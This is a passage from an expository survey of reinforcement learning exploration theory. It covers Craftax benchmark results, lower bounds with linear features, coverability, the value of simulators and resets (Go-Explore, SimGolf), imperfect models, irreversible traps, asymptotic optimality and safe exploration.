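where $N(s_i)$ is the number of visits to the $i$-th state on the way. Ten states with 9 visits each give 0.35, and ten states with 99 visits each give 0.90. A state with a high score is no longer on the frontier, because the agent can already reach it along a well-known route. Sotirchos and colleagues report better results than rival methods in environments with rare rewards. But those environments are discrete, and the score uses ordinary visit counts, so a camera would bring back the original problem.

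A third approach has no bonus. Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying*, argue that exploration is useful only because an agent meets similar situations again. With a single try, the best choice is whatever now looks best. They therefore train the agent to maximise the best result of several tries. Suppose one of two buttons pays 1 point, and the right button is the paying one with probability 0.75. An agent with one try should always press right, for an expected 0.75. An agent that gets the better of two tries, and presses right with probability $p$ each time, expects

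$$0.75\,\big[1-(1-p)^2\big]+0.25\,\big[1-p^2\big]$$

This reaches its maximum, 0.81, at $p=0.75$. The agent now tries the left button a quarter of the time, although it gets no reward for novelty. In larger tasks the agent can't go back and retry, so it uses its own value estimates to judge what the other tries would have earned. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting behaviour looks more like random variation than a plan to gather information.

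### Twenty billion steps of Craftax

Much of this recent work uses Craftax, a survival game that generates a new random world for each episode. The agent gathers materials, makes tools and armour, learns spells and fights its way down through a dungeon. It earns a reward the first time it completes each of 67 achievements in an episode, for a maximum total reward of 226. An episode lasts up to 100,000 steps but ends early if the agent dies.

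Nishimori and colleagues ran each method for a billion steps. PPO reached 9.3 per cent of the maximum. With an *entropy bonus*, a standard term that keeps the policy from becoming too predictable, it reached 11.66 per cent. Adding RND's novelty bonus raised this to 11.68 per cent, and their own retrying method reached 11.87 per cent with neither bonus. The last three results differ by no more than the variation between runs. The novelty bonus therefore made no measurable difference, which fits what Taïga and co-authors found in Atari.

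Cornelisse (September 2026) reported a far better result in *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*. Her agent earned 162 points, 71 per cent of the maximum, and reached the sixth dungeon level. She trained it from scratch for 20 billion steps, using PPO and a 14-million-parameter network with memory. The agent had 20 times as much experience as those of Nishimori and colleagues, but the setups differ in other ways, so the extra experience may not account for the whole gain.

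Cornelisse also measured how far random behaviour gets by running an untrained network for 1,000 episodes of up to 10,000 steps. It completed only 14 of the 67 achievements at least once. It made a wooden pickaxe easily, but placed a stone in only about 1 per cent of episodes and entered the dungeon in 0.4 per cent. The agent could reach the other 53 achievements only after it had learned something. As with the lock that gives a point for every correct press, each new skill brings a reward and makes further achievements possible to reach by chance.

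A machine that takes 10 steps a second would need 63 years for 20 billion steps. Cornelisse could collect that much experience because Craftax is a very fast simulated game, of which a computer can run many copies at once, and because a new game starts after each death. Results like hers, and those in Atari, show how much experience these methods need. They do not show that an agent in the real world could gather it. (One of the game's own developers, who knew the rules thoroughly, needed about five hours of play for a first perfect run, according to *The Craftax Benchmark*.)

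### Why good features are not enough

An agent in a large environment must generalise, so theorists have asked what kind of generalisation makes fast learning possible. A natural assumption is that the designer has found good features. Each state and action has a list of $d$ known numbers, $\phi(s,a)$, and the best attainable values are a weighted sum of them:

$$Q^*(s,a)=\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)$$

The agent then has only the $d$ weights in $\theta$ to learn, however many states there are. In ordinary regression, $d$ well-chosen examples with correct labels would be enough, but in reinforcement learning the agent may still need exponentially many episodes.

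Du, Kakade and co-authors (2020) proved this for features that represent the best values approximately. Their proof relies on the fact that a space with many dimensions has room for a huge number of directions nearly at right angles to each other. With 1,000 features, one can choose about six million directions with no two overlapping by more than 0.25, on a scale where identical directions score 1. Suppose each direction represents a different path through a branching maze, and only one path ends in a reward. If $\theta$ points in the direction of that path, the weighted sum gives it the correct value of 1 and gives every other path at most 0.25 instead of 0. The features can therefore represent the values fairly accurately, but trying one path reveals almost nothing about the others, so the agent has to search them one by one.

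Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2021) constructed environments without the remaining error, where the best values are exactly linear in the features. They proved that the number of samples must still grow exponentially with either the number of features or the length of the task, whichever gives the smaller number, even if the agent has a simulator. Their environments have an enormous number of actions.

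Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021) added the assumption that the best action in each state is better than the second best by a fixed margin. An agent with a simulator can then learn efficiently, but an agent without one still faces an exponential lower bound. In their environment, each wrong action has a substantial chance of ending the useful part of the episode, so the agent rarely reaches the late rewards that would reveal the right action. With a simulator, it could sample those late states directly.

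These are worst-case results, like the bounds for small environments, so they do not imply that Atari games are this hard. But they rule out a general guarantee that assumes only that the features can represent the best values.

### Conditions that make large environments learnable

The guarantee holds under the stronger assumption of a *linear MDP*, where the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in the features. Jin and co-authors (2020) proved that an optimistic algorithm then has regret of about $\sqrt{d^3H^3T}$ over $T$ steps, regardless of the number of states. While the agent is learning, it has to use wrong estimates of future value in the Bellman equation. In a linear MDP, the result is still always a weighted sum of the features. If only the optimal values are linear, the features may be unable to represent the result, and errors can build up from step to step.

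*Coverability* describes the environment without reference to features. Xie, Foster and co-authors introduced it in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Let $d_h^\pi(s,a)$ be the probability that an agent with policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$. The coverability coefficient is

$$C=\min_{\mu_1,\dots,\mu_H}\ \max_{\pi,h,s,a}\ \frac{d_h^\pi(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)}$$

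Each $\mu_h$ is a probability distribution over combinations of state and action at step $h$. A small $C$ means that one fixed set of distributions covers everything any policy might do, because no policy visits any combination more than $C$ times as often as $\mu_h$ does. The agent does not need to know these distributions. Xie and co-authors show that $C$ also has a simpler form:

$$C=\max_h\sum_{s,a}\max_\pi d_h^\pi(s,a)$$

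For each combination, take the highest probability with which any policy can reach it at step $h$. Add up these probabilities at each step, then pick the step with the largest total.

At step 15 of the lock, the agent is either at position 15 or in the dead state, and it has two buttons in each. For each of these four combinations, some policy reaches it with certainty, so the total is 4. The total is also 4 at every other step after the first, however long the lock is. Adding the camera doesn't change the total, even though no picture ever appears twice. Each picture of position 15 has only a tiny chance of appearing, but these chances add up to 1 for each button. Coverability therefore reflects the similarity between pictures of the same position, which visit counts do not.

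It also identifies environments where no such judgement helps. In the version of the lock where every sequence of presses leads to a different state, each of the $2^{20}$ possible states at step 20 has a policy that reaches it with certainty, so the coefficient is 1,048,576.

Xie and co-authors prove that regret over $K$ episodes can be as low as about

$$H\sqrt{C\,K\log|\mathcal F|}$$

when the total reward in an episode is at most 1. Here $|\mathcal F|$ is the number of value functions the agent considers possible. They assume that this set is closed under the Bellman equation, so that putting any member into the right-hand side gives another member. For an average loss of 0.1 in the plain 20-step lock, with one candidate for each code, the formula requires about two million episodes, more than random pressing takes. For a lock with 100 positions, it requires about 280 million, compared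 with $10^{30}$ for random pressing. Their algorithm is still only a theoretical one, because it has to search the entire set of candidates for the most optimistic value function that fits the data, which is not feasible for large neural networks.

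## What a simulator or a reset would save

With episodic resets, a directed agent may need 840 presses to open the plain 20-step lock, although it has only 42 combinations of state and button to test. It uses the other presses to wait in the dead state or repeat correct presses it already knows. A simulator or a local reset makes those extra presses unnecessary.

### The lock under stronger access

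An agent with a simulator simulates pressing the left button at position 1. If that leads to the dead state, it simulates the right button, and then it goes on to position 2. An agent with local resets does much the same on the lock itself, saving the state before each press and restoring it after a wrong one.

The numbers in the table are counts of single presses or queries. The careful agent in the last column knows that the dead state is useless and tests new buttons only at the furthest position it has reached.

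| Form of access | Most presses or queries needed | Average for a careful agent |
|---|---|---|
| Known model | 0 | 0 |
| Simulator | 42 | 30 |
| Local resets | 42 | 30 |
| Episodic resets | 840 (42 episodes) | 220 (11 episodes) |

On average, the careful agent guesses wrong at half the positions, so it needs 1.5 tries per position with a simulator or local resets. If it also knew that each position has exactly one correct button, it would need only 20 simulator queries, because testing one button shows which of the two is correct. With local resets it would still need 30 presses on average, since it has to press the correct button to move on. With a simulator, the agent also makes all its mistakes in simulation, then opens the real lock on the first attempt with zero regret.

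Local resets help even an agent that keeps no record of which buttons it has pressed. Suppose it presses at random, saves its state whenever it reaches a new position, and returns to the latest saved state after every wrong press. It needs an average of two presses per position, or 40 in total, compared with 21 million for random pressing with episodic resets.

### Go-Explore

Ecoffet and co-authors applied this idea to Atari games in Go-Explore, a method they published in 2019 and developed further in 2021. The program keeps an archive of game states it has reached and treats similar screens as one entry. It picks an entry, restores that state in the emulator, takes random actions for a while, adds any new states to the archive, and repeats. According to Mhammedi and colleagues, Go-Explore beat the best agents trained without local resets at *Montezuma's Revenge* by a large margin, and nobody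 had closed the gap by 2024.

One objection is that Go-Explore solved an easier problem. The agents that learned with novelty bonuses had to play their way back to a distant room each time, while Go-Explore could load a saved state there. Its lead therefore reflects both a better exploration method and greater access to the simulator.

We can separate the two effects in the lock. Suppose the agent has no save file but writes down the presses that led to its furthest position. In each episode it repeats them and then presses at random. It fails once per position on average, so it opens the lock in about 21 episodes, or 420 presses. Going back before exploring therefore reduces the number of presses from 21 million to 420, and a save file would reduce it further, to 40. Most of the reduction comes from going back before exploring, which an agent with only episodic resets can also do.

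Repeating recorded actions works only if they always have the same effects. If each correct press had a 10 per cent chance of slipping into the dead state, a sequence of 19 would succeed only 14 per cent of the time. An agent with a save file would avoid this problem while exploring, but it would still have to play without the file afterwards. Go-Explore therefore has a second phase, which trains a policy to reproduce the best recorded games under varying conditions.

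### Nearly the same number of samples in the worst case

For environments with few enough states to list, theorists know almost exactly how many simulator queries an agent needs. With $S$ states, $A$ actions, discount factor $\gamma$ and tolerated error $\varepsilon$, the number is about

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$$

apart from constants and logarithms. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, proved that this many queries are both sufficient and necessary for estimating the value of every action to within a small $\varepsilon$. A good estimate doesn't automatically give an equally good policy, because small errors in the estimates can lead to a wrong choice at many steps in a row. Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2020), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, showed that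 the same number also suffices for finding a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, for errors up to $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma}$. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, present a theorem by Li and co-authors that extends this to every possible error.

With a simulator, the agent needs no exploration bonus. It queries every combination of state and action equally often, records how often each next state follows, and computes the best policy for the resulting table.

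With 1,000 states, 10 actions, a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99 and an error of 10 out of a possible 100, learning from a simulator takes 10,000 queries per combination of state and action, or $10^8$ in total. The constants and the logarithm in Azar and colleagues' theorem would multiply that by nearly a thousand. The number of queries per combination depends little on the number of states. With a million states, 10,000 queries about an action could reveal at most 1 per cent of the possible next states. The resulting table of transition probabilities would describe the environment poorly, but the policy computed from it would still be good. Chi and colleagues' bounds show that in the hardest environments plain Q-learning needs $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as many queries, which is 100 times as many in this example.

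To compare these figures with the number of samples needed without a simulator, we need a common unit. Some theoretical work, such as *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), counts a whole episode as one sample, equivalent to $H$ simulator queries. If we count single steps and treat episodes of 100 steps as comparable to a discount factor of 0.99, the earlier formulas give between $10^8$ and $10^{10}$ real steps for an environment whose rules stay the same throughout the episode. If the rules may differ at each step, the agent has to learn about each state separately for each of the 100 steps, and it needs about $10^{10}$ samples with or without a simulator. In the worst case, then, a simulator reduces the number of samples little, if at all. Most of the samples go towards telling similar actions apart, and a simulator query is no more informative than a real step.

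A simulator query usually takes far less time than a real step. At a million queries a second, a computer runs $10^8$ of them in 100 seconds, whereas a machine that takes 10 steps a second needs about 116 days for the same number. A simulator also avoids physical damage, such as the parcels a robot drops while it learns.

The formulas also don't show how long it takes to reach rare states. Suppose a lift fails on one round in 1,000, and the delivery robot needs to see 100 failures to learn how to deal with them. It has to make about 100,000 rounds, but with a simulator it could start from the failure and get the same experience in 100 queries. The episodic guarantee concerns the total reward from the starting state, which a rare failure hardly affects. The simulator guarantee covers every state, so it would still hold if the robot moved to a building where the lift fails every day.

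### Double sampling

In large environments, resets can also reduce how much the agent has to know in advance. The agent usually starts with a set of candidate value functions, such as all the functions a given neural network can represent, and has to find the right one. It can do this by checking whether each candidate satisfies the Bellman equation. If an action has random effects, observing its outcome once is not enough for this check.

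Suppose a robot takes a lift that leads to an open door half the time and to a locked door half the time. The open door then brings a reward of 1 and the locked door 0. The correct values are 0.5 for taking the lift, 1 at the open door and 0 at the locked one. A wrong candidate gives 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25. The agent compares each value with what happens next and squares the difference:

| | Correct candidate | Wrong candidate |
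|---|---|---|
| Average squared error at the lift | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Average squared error at the door | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Total | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The wrong candidate has half the error of the correct one. If $Q$ is the candidate's value for an action and $y$ is the reward plus the value it assigns to the next state, the average squared error is

$$\mathbb E\big[(Q-y)^2\big]=\big(Q-\mathbb E[y]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(y)$$

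Only the first term measures whether the candidate violates the Bellman equation. The second measures how much the outcome varies, and it penalises the correct candidate for assigning very different values to the two doors.

The agent could remove the second term by taking the same action twice from the same state and multiplying the two errors instead of squaring one. For the correct candidate, the product is 0.25 half the time and −0.25 the other half, so it averages zero. The need for a second, independent outcome is called the *double sampling* problem. Without local resets, an agent in a large environment may never return to the same state to get that outcome.

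With local resets, the agent can return to the lift any number of times. If it averages 100 outcomes before squaring the error, the variance term shrinks by a factor of 100. The correct candidate's total error then falls to 0.0025, while the wrong candidate's stays above 0.06 because of its errors at the doors.

### What local resets make possible

Mhammedi and colleagues built an algorithm called SimGolf on this idea. It repeats four steps:

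1. Among the candidates it has not ruled out, choose the one that promises the highest reward.
2. Follow that candidate's policy for one episode.
3. Return to each state of the episode, repeat the action taken there many times, and average the outcomes.
4. Rule out every candidate whose total squared error is too large.

Algorithms without local resets can instead correct for the variance by estimating it from the best-fitting candidate value function. This requires a set of candidates that is closed under the Bellman equation, as in the guarantee by Xie and co-authors. That condition is hard to meet, and adding candidates can break it, because applying the equation to a new candidate may produce a function outside the set. SimGolf requires only that the set contain the optimal value function.

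Its guarantee also assumes that the environment has a small coverability coefficient $C$. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, with $|\mathcal Q|$ candidates and a failure probability of $\delta$, it needs about

$$\frac{H^5C^2\log(|\mathcal Q|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^4}$$

episodes or partial episodes. For the plain 20-step lock, with one candidate per code, an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.1, the formula gives about eight trillion, far more than the million episodes that random pressing takes. As with the bound by Xie and co-authors, the advantage appears only in longer locks. With 100 positions, the formula gives about $10^{17}$, compared with $10^{30}$ for random pressing.

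SimGolf's guarantee also covers the *Exogenous Block MDP*, a problem that earlier algorithms could solve only in special cases. An example is a robot whose camera shows passers-by and changing daylight, which follow their own patterns but neither respond to the robot's actions nor affect its reward. Earlier methods required either that the part of the environment the robot controls be deterministic or that the camera image separate into relevant and irrelevant parts. With local resets, the number of episodes depends on how many states the robot can influence, not on how many different images the camera produces. The agent still needs a set of possible ways to recognise those states, including a correct one.

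Like the algorithm by Xie and co-authors, SimGolf is impractical because it searches for the most optimistic candidate. Mhammedi and colleagues therefore designed a second algorithm, RVFS (Recursive Value Function Search), which avoids this search but requires stronger assumptions. RVFS stores a small set of states and actions for each step of the task. It returns to them, follows its current policy from there, and tests whether its value estimates hold in the states it reaches. If a test fails, it adds that state to the set and estimates the values again. Like Go-Explore, RVFS selects states to revisit, but it selects them by testing its value estimates.

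Mhammedi and colleagues conjecture that SimGolf's assumptions would be too weak for an agent without local resets, but nobody has shown this. For a full simulator, Wang, Wang and Kakade proved such a gap with an exponential lower bound, under different assumptions.

### When even a simulator is not enough

Some agents start with candidate policies instead of candidate value functions. This requires less knowledge, because a policy specifies only what to do, not how much reward to expect. But it also gives the agent less to test, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved that such an agent may need exponentially many samples even with a full simulator.

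The proof uses a lock with $H$ steps, seen through a camera. After the first step, a working position can produce $2^H$ different pictures and the dead state can produce $2^{2H}$, which is about a million and a trillion for a 20-step lock. The agent can query the simulator about any picture, but a picture chosen at random shows a working position only about once in a million tries. Local resets let the agent return to a picture it has already seen and try each button. Both buttons lead to new pictures and neither brings a reward, so the agent may have to follow both branches, and the number of branches doubles at every step.

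The coverability coefficient in this proof is only 2, but the result doesn't contradict SimGolf's guarantee. Translating the candidate policies into candidate value functions would produce so many functions that even the logarithm of their number, which appears in SimGolf's bound, grows exponentially with the length of the lock.

A μ-reset, which starts the agent in a randomly drawn state, has a different weakness. Krishnamurthy and colleagues add a third kind of state, a decoy that the agent can never reach from the normal start. Decoys work like the correct positions except that the rewards at the last step are reversed. A random start gives a correct position a quarter of the time, a decoy a quarter of the time and a dead state half the time, and a dead state now gives 1 point with probability one half. The right code earns the point every time from a correct position and half the time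 from a dead state, so it succeeds half the time overall. Every other code also succeeds half the time, so the agent learns nothing from its results.

An agent that can also return to an exact picture can solve this lock. At the last step, it presses each button several times from the same picture to see which one gives a reward. It can then tell correct positions from decoys and work backwards. Krishnamurthy and colleagues turned this into an algorithm that combines μ-resets with local resets. It needs only polynomially many samples in any Block MDP, provided the random starts cover the environment well enough. The algorithm uses the pictures it samples to build a small artificial environment in which every candidate policy gets about as much reward as it would in the real one, then picks the best policy there.

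In that proof about μ-resets, none of the candidate policies is optimal. Krishnamurthy and colleagues showed that two standard algorithms can fail even when one of the policies is optimal, but left open whether μ-resets alone suffice in that case. Li (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets*, has since characterised how many samples that case requires.

A simulator is more useful to such an agent if the best action in every state is better than the other candidates' actions by a margin $\Delta$. For this case, Mou, Wen and Chen (2020) prove a bound of about $Hd\,(1/\Delta^2+1/\varepsilon)$ samples in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with Policy Space Generalization*, where $H$ is the number of steps, $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error and $d$ is the *eluder dimension* of the candidate policies. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest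 series of comparisons between two actions in which the agent can still learn something new from each comparison. One of their examples is a family of $2^{20}$, or about a million, policies with an eluder dimension of only 20. With 20 steps and a margin and error of 0.1, the formula gives 44,000 samples, regardless of the number of states. The lock has no such margin, because both buttons in the dead state are equally worthless. Without a simulator, Mou and colleagues have a comparable result only for deterministic environments.

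### A simulator with one mistake

All these results assume a perfect simulator, but Jiang showed in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model* that a single error can make a simulator useless.

His example is a grid in which the agent must find the only gate to a reward, and an episode ends when the agent hits an obstacle. Suppose a wall has 1,000 identical panels and one of them is the gate. Without a map, the agent tries about 500 panels on average. A map that is correct except for showing the gate as solid doesn't reduce that number. Even if the agent knows the map has exactly one error, the error could be at any panel.

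A map can predict at least as much reward as the real environment offers and still show a gate in the wrong place. The agent goes there, hits a solid panel and corrects the map, which then has no gate. The original map contains no useful information, because anyone could have made it by marking a random panel.

Jiang requires the map to stay optimistic while the agent corrects it. Whichever errors the agent has fixed so far, the best policy on the corrected map must still have a predicted return at least as high as the best return achievable in reality. A map with the real gate and three false ones meets this condition, and the agent finds the way through in at most four attempts. As in optimistic exploration generally, the agent corrects a false gate by going there, but it has no reason to visit a real gate that the map shows as a solid wall.

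Under this condition, the agent can learn by repairing its model:

1. Compute the best policy in the current model.
2. Try it in the real environment, and stop if it earns roughly what the model predicts.
3. Otherwise keep following the policy and record what happens, until some action in some state has enough observations.
4. Replace the model's prediction for that action with the observed frequencies, and return to step 1.

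If the simulator is substantially wrong about $X$ combinations of state and action, and the total reward in an episode is at most 1, this takes about

$$\frac{X\,\big(X+\log(1/\delta)\big)\,H^4}{\varepsilon^3}$$

real episodes. For three errors, 20 steps, an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.1, that is about 2.5 billion, an absurd number for a wall with three false gates. But the number of panels doesn't appear in the formula, so the bound would be the same for a wall of any length. The agent has to alternate between the model and reality. Jiang proved that no algorithm has a polynomial guarantee if it must finish with one before turning to the other.

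If the model becomes too pessimistic while it is being corrected, the guarantee weakens but doesn't always disappear. The agent still does about as well as the most pessimistic of the partly corrected models predicts. For example, if a map doesn't show the main gate but correctly shows a smaller reward elsewhere, the agent will get at least the smaller reward.

Training in several simulators may also compensate for the ways each one differs from reality. In *PAC Reinforcement Learning without Real-World Feedback* (Zhong, Deshmukh and Scott, 2019), an agent practises in simulators that look different and give different rewards, then enters a real environment drawn from the same distribution as the simulators, where it gets no reward signal. It uses its real experience only to learn what each state looks like, and from this it infers which policy to follow. The guarantee requires fewer real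 samples than earlier results for learning directly in such an environment, but it assumes that actions have exactly the same effects in every simulator as in reality.

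## Mistakes that cannot be undone

With no reset and no simulator, the first wrong press in the combination lock is final, and even a directed agent has only a one in 1,048,576 ($2^{-20}$) chance of opening it. No algorithm can do better if the code was set by tossing a coin for each position. The correct buttons for earlier positions reveal nothing about the next one, so each new press is right with probability one half.

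Spare machines can take the place of a reset. Suppose 21 robots face locks with the same code, one after another, and each starts with the records of those before it. At most 20 of them end up in the dead state, so at least one opens its lock. This works for an owner who can spare 20 robots, but not for a hospital treating a patient, who cannot be replaced.

### Heaven or Hell

The lock is an extreme case, because only one code in a million works. Permanent mistakes defeat an agent even when it has only two actions. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem in which one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which.

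*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example that is easy to calculate. In one environment, the agent earns 1 per step as long as it takes action *a*. If it ever takes action *b*, it earns 0 from then on, whatever it does. A second environment swaps *a* and *b*. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent starts with *a*. Over $T$ steps, its expected loss is at least $(1-p)T$ in the first environment and at least $pT$ in the second. These bounds add up to $T$, so the expected loss is at least $T/2$ in one of the two environments. Regret therefore grows in proportion to time, as it does for an agent that never learns.

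Avoiding all risk can also lose reward permanently. Suppose a robot has a safe routine that earns 0.5 per step, and there is a door it has never opened. Behind the door is either a place where it would earn 1 per step forever or an open lift shaft. Opening the door may lose the robot the 0.5 it already earns, but never opening it could mean missing an extra 0.5 per step for as long as the robot runs.

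The general argument has four premises:

1. The agent can find out what an action does only by taking it.
2. An untried action may be much better than anything the agent knows, so leaving it untried may cost reward at every later step.
3. The same action may lead into a *trap*, a set of states that the agent cannot leave and from which the better rewards are out of reach.
4. Everything the agent has observed so far fits both possibilities equally well.

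If all four hold, every algorithm has some environment in which it keeps losing a fixed amount per step. A theory that guarantees low regret has to drop at least one of them.

### How most theory avoids the problem

Most theory assumes that the agent can't be permanently trapped, either because it is reset after each episode or because the environment is *communicating*, meaning that the agent can get from every state to every other.

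Other work allows traps but changes what the agent is compared with. Kosoy describes a form of episodic regret without real resets, which compares the agent in each episode with the best it could do given its behaviour in earlier episodes. If a robot falls down the stairs in the third episode, every later comparison starts from the bottom of the stairs, so the robot can have low regret even if it never delivers another parcel. Plaut and colleagues point out that this kind of standard counts an agent in Hell as a success, because all actions there are equally good. According to Kosoy, algorithms that guarantee low regret of this kind in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep trying actions at random.

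Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, argue that assuming a world without traps, where every mistake can be undone, is less harmless than many other simplifying assumptions. An algorithm designed for one kind of random noise often performs only slightly worse with another kind, but one designed for a world without traps may fail completely in a world that has them, because it does nothing to avoid them. The assumption suits a video game much better than Kosoy's examples, which include spacecraft, surgery and rescue work.

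### Why a trapped agent can count as optimal

Some theorists study agents that could be in any *computable* environment, meaning one whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. Such an environment may contain traps, change its rules over time or never return to the same state. No agent can achieve low regret in all of these environments, so in 2011 Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter proposed the weaker goal of eventually acting as well as possible.

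Let $h_t$ be the history up to step $t$, and scale values so that 1 stands for the largest possible reward at every future step. An agent with policy $\pi$ is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment,

$$V^*(h_t)-V^\pi(h_t)\to 0$$

with probability 1. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if only the average shortfall has to disappear:

$$\frac1t\sum_{k=1}^{t}\big[V^*(h_k)-V^\pi(h_k)\big]\to 0$$

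Suppose one button gives 1 point two thirds of the time and another gives 1 point one third of the time. An agent given these probabilities that still presses the worse button at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on does so 1,000 times in the first million steps. Its average shortfall goes to zero, so it meets the weak standard. It fails the strong one because its expected reward is still a third of a point short at every such step, however late.

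An agent can meet both standards in this example by exploring at step $t$ with probability $1/t$. It explores about 14 times in the first million steps and about another 14 times by the trillionth. It never stops exploring permanently, but its chance of exploring at a given step approaches zero as $t$ grows.

Lattimore and Hutter showed that no deterministic policy can meet the strong standard in all computable environments, and Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, listed the standard as impossible to meet. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, then found a randomised agent, Inq, that meets it, provided the agent doesn't become ever more far-sighted. The more Inq expects to learn from exploring, the more likely it is to explore.

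Both standards, like Kakade's count of bad steps, compare the agent with the best policy *from its present position*, so an agent in the lock's dead state has no shortfall. Leike and Hutter add that an agent can meet the weak standard by steering into a trap where the best policy is simple. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), shows that asymptotic optimality leads to regret that grows more slowly than time, but only if the agent can recover from its mistakes.

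### An agent that tries everything

An agent that has fallen into a trap can still count as asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues proved that, in dangerous environments, an asymptotically optimal agent will almost unavoidably fall into one.

Their theorem assumes that the true environment has "No Heaven", meaning that the agent's prospects never approach receiving the maximum reward at every step from then on. The agent may still receive the maximum reward occasionally, even infinitely many times. Under this assumption, if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible.

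An event is accessible if the agent keeps coming back to some recognisable situation in which a fixed plan would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. For example, a robot may pass an open lift shaft every day, and one roll forward might send it over the edge.

1. Suppose the robot has rolled towards the shaft $n$ times and never does so again, although it keeps passing.
2. Imagine an environment that is identical to the real one until the robot rolls forward for the next time, and then pays the maximum reward forever. This environment is computable, so the robot has to do well in it too.
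3. The robot never rolls forward again, so its experience is the same in both environments. In the imagined one, the best available value is 1 whenever it passes the shaft, but the No Heaven assumption keeps its own value below 1 by a margin.
4. The shortfall in the imagined environment therefore never disappears, which contradicts strong asymptotic optimality. The robot must roll forward infinitely often.
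5. If each attempt destroys it with probability at least $q$, it survives $n$ attempts with probability at most $(1-q)^n$. With $q=0.01$, that is 0.7 per cent after 500 attempts, and it goes to zero.

Cohen and colleagues extend the argument to longer plans by induction. They also prove a version for weakly optimal agents, which requires the situation to recur in a fraction of all steps that does not shrink to zero.

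The theorem's title refers to the case where the event is the agent's destruction. Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave "destroyed" undefined, because the theorem holds for any event. A reader may take it to mean that all future rewards are 0, or that actions no longer affect anything. They call an agent "incapacitated" if its destruction has become inaccessible. They argue that a capable agent in the real world can normally destroy itself, so one that no longer can has probably lost many other abilities too. They accept that this doesn't apply to a chess program. "Incapacitated" also seems too strong a word for a robot in a padded hall, which cannot destroy itself but may do its job well.

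The accident in the theorem results from exploration, not from the agent seeking its own destruction, and the theorem applies equally to welcome events, such as finding a shortcut. The theorem sets no time limit, so the accident could come after a billion years. An agent that rules out some computable environments in advance may avoid the accident altogether. The robot, for example, could have a built-in assumption that lift shafts never lead to unlimited reward.

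Most people make assumptions of this kind. One of the researchers who proved the theorem wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing a huge opportunity.

### An agent that stops exploring

A Bayesian agent chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under its prior, so it explores only when the expected gain outweighs the risk.

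Cohen and colleagues give an example with two buttons. The first always pays 0.5. The second pays 0 until some unknown moment and 1 from then on, but that moment may never come. The agent starts with a probability of one half that it never comes and one quarter that the button pays from the start, with the rest spread over later moments. Its discount factor is 0.9. If it tries the second button once at the beginning and otherwise keeps to the first, its expected value is

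$$0.25\times1+0.75\times0.9\times0.5=0.5875$$

Exploring is worth more to the agent than the 0.5 it would get otherwise. Suppose the agent also tries the button at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the button will never give a reward is now 102/103. One more try is worth at most about 0.455, less than the 0.5 the agent can get without it, so the agent never tries again. If the button starts to give rewards at step 101, the agent misses half of the available reward forever.

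This agent is not asymptotically optimal, and Cohen and colleagues consider its behaviour reasonable. But whether it is reasonable depends on its prior. Leike and Hutter studied AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that gives every computable environment some probability, and constructed a prior that can stop the agent from ever exploring.

A prior can keep an agent in any routine, such as staying in the mail room. The prior gives most of its weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the routine but sends it to "hell", with a reward of 0 forever, as soon as it does anything else. If this environment has a probability of 99 per cent, any departure is worth at most about 0.01, so the agent keeps to the routine as long as it expects more than that from it. The agent can't discover its mistake, because the environment with hell and the normal one look identical until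 it departs from the routine.

Leike and Hutter call this the *dogmatic prior*. In a task where the agent has to predict a sequence of zeros and ones, it could keep the agent to a routine that gets only a third of them right, although tossing a coin would get half. The agent is still open-minded in the usual Bayesian sense, because it gives no environment zero probability. Leike and Hutter consider such priors unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. They conclude that the agent needs an extra reason to explore, but doubt that asymptotic optimality is the right reason. BayesExp, an agent that meets the weak standard of asymptotic optimality, has to take exploratory actions that it rates as very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

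### Safe exploration and the knowledge it needs

Researchers who study *safe exploration* look for ways an agent can learn without making mistakes it cannot undo. Each method needs some knowledge that the agent could not have gained safely by itself.

An agent may be given a safety rule in advance. In a *constrained* MDP, the agent must maximise reward while keeping its costs under a limit. In some of this work, it knows from the start exactly which actions cause a catastrophe. In other work, it has to learn the constraint, but with help. According to Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, the two most relevant results of this type assume that the agent already has a safe policy with a margin to spare, is reset periodically, and can observe the safety costs.

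A delivery robot might use last year's route as its safe policy, and the margin leaves it some room to experiment. In the lock, the only policy that never enters the dead state is the code, so giving the agent a safe policy would solve the whole problem.

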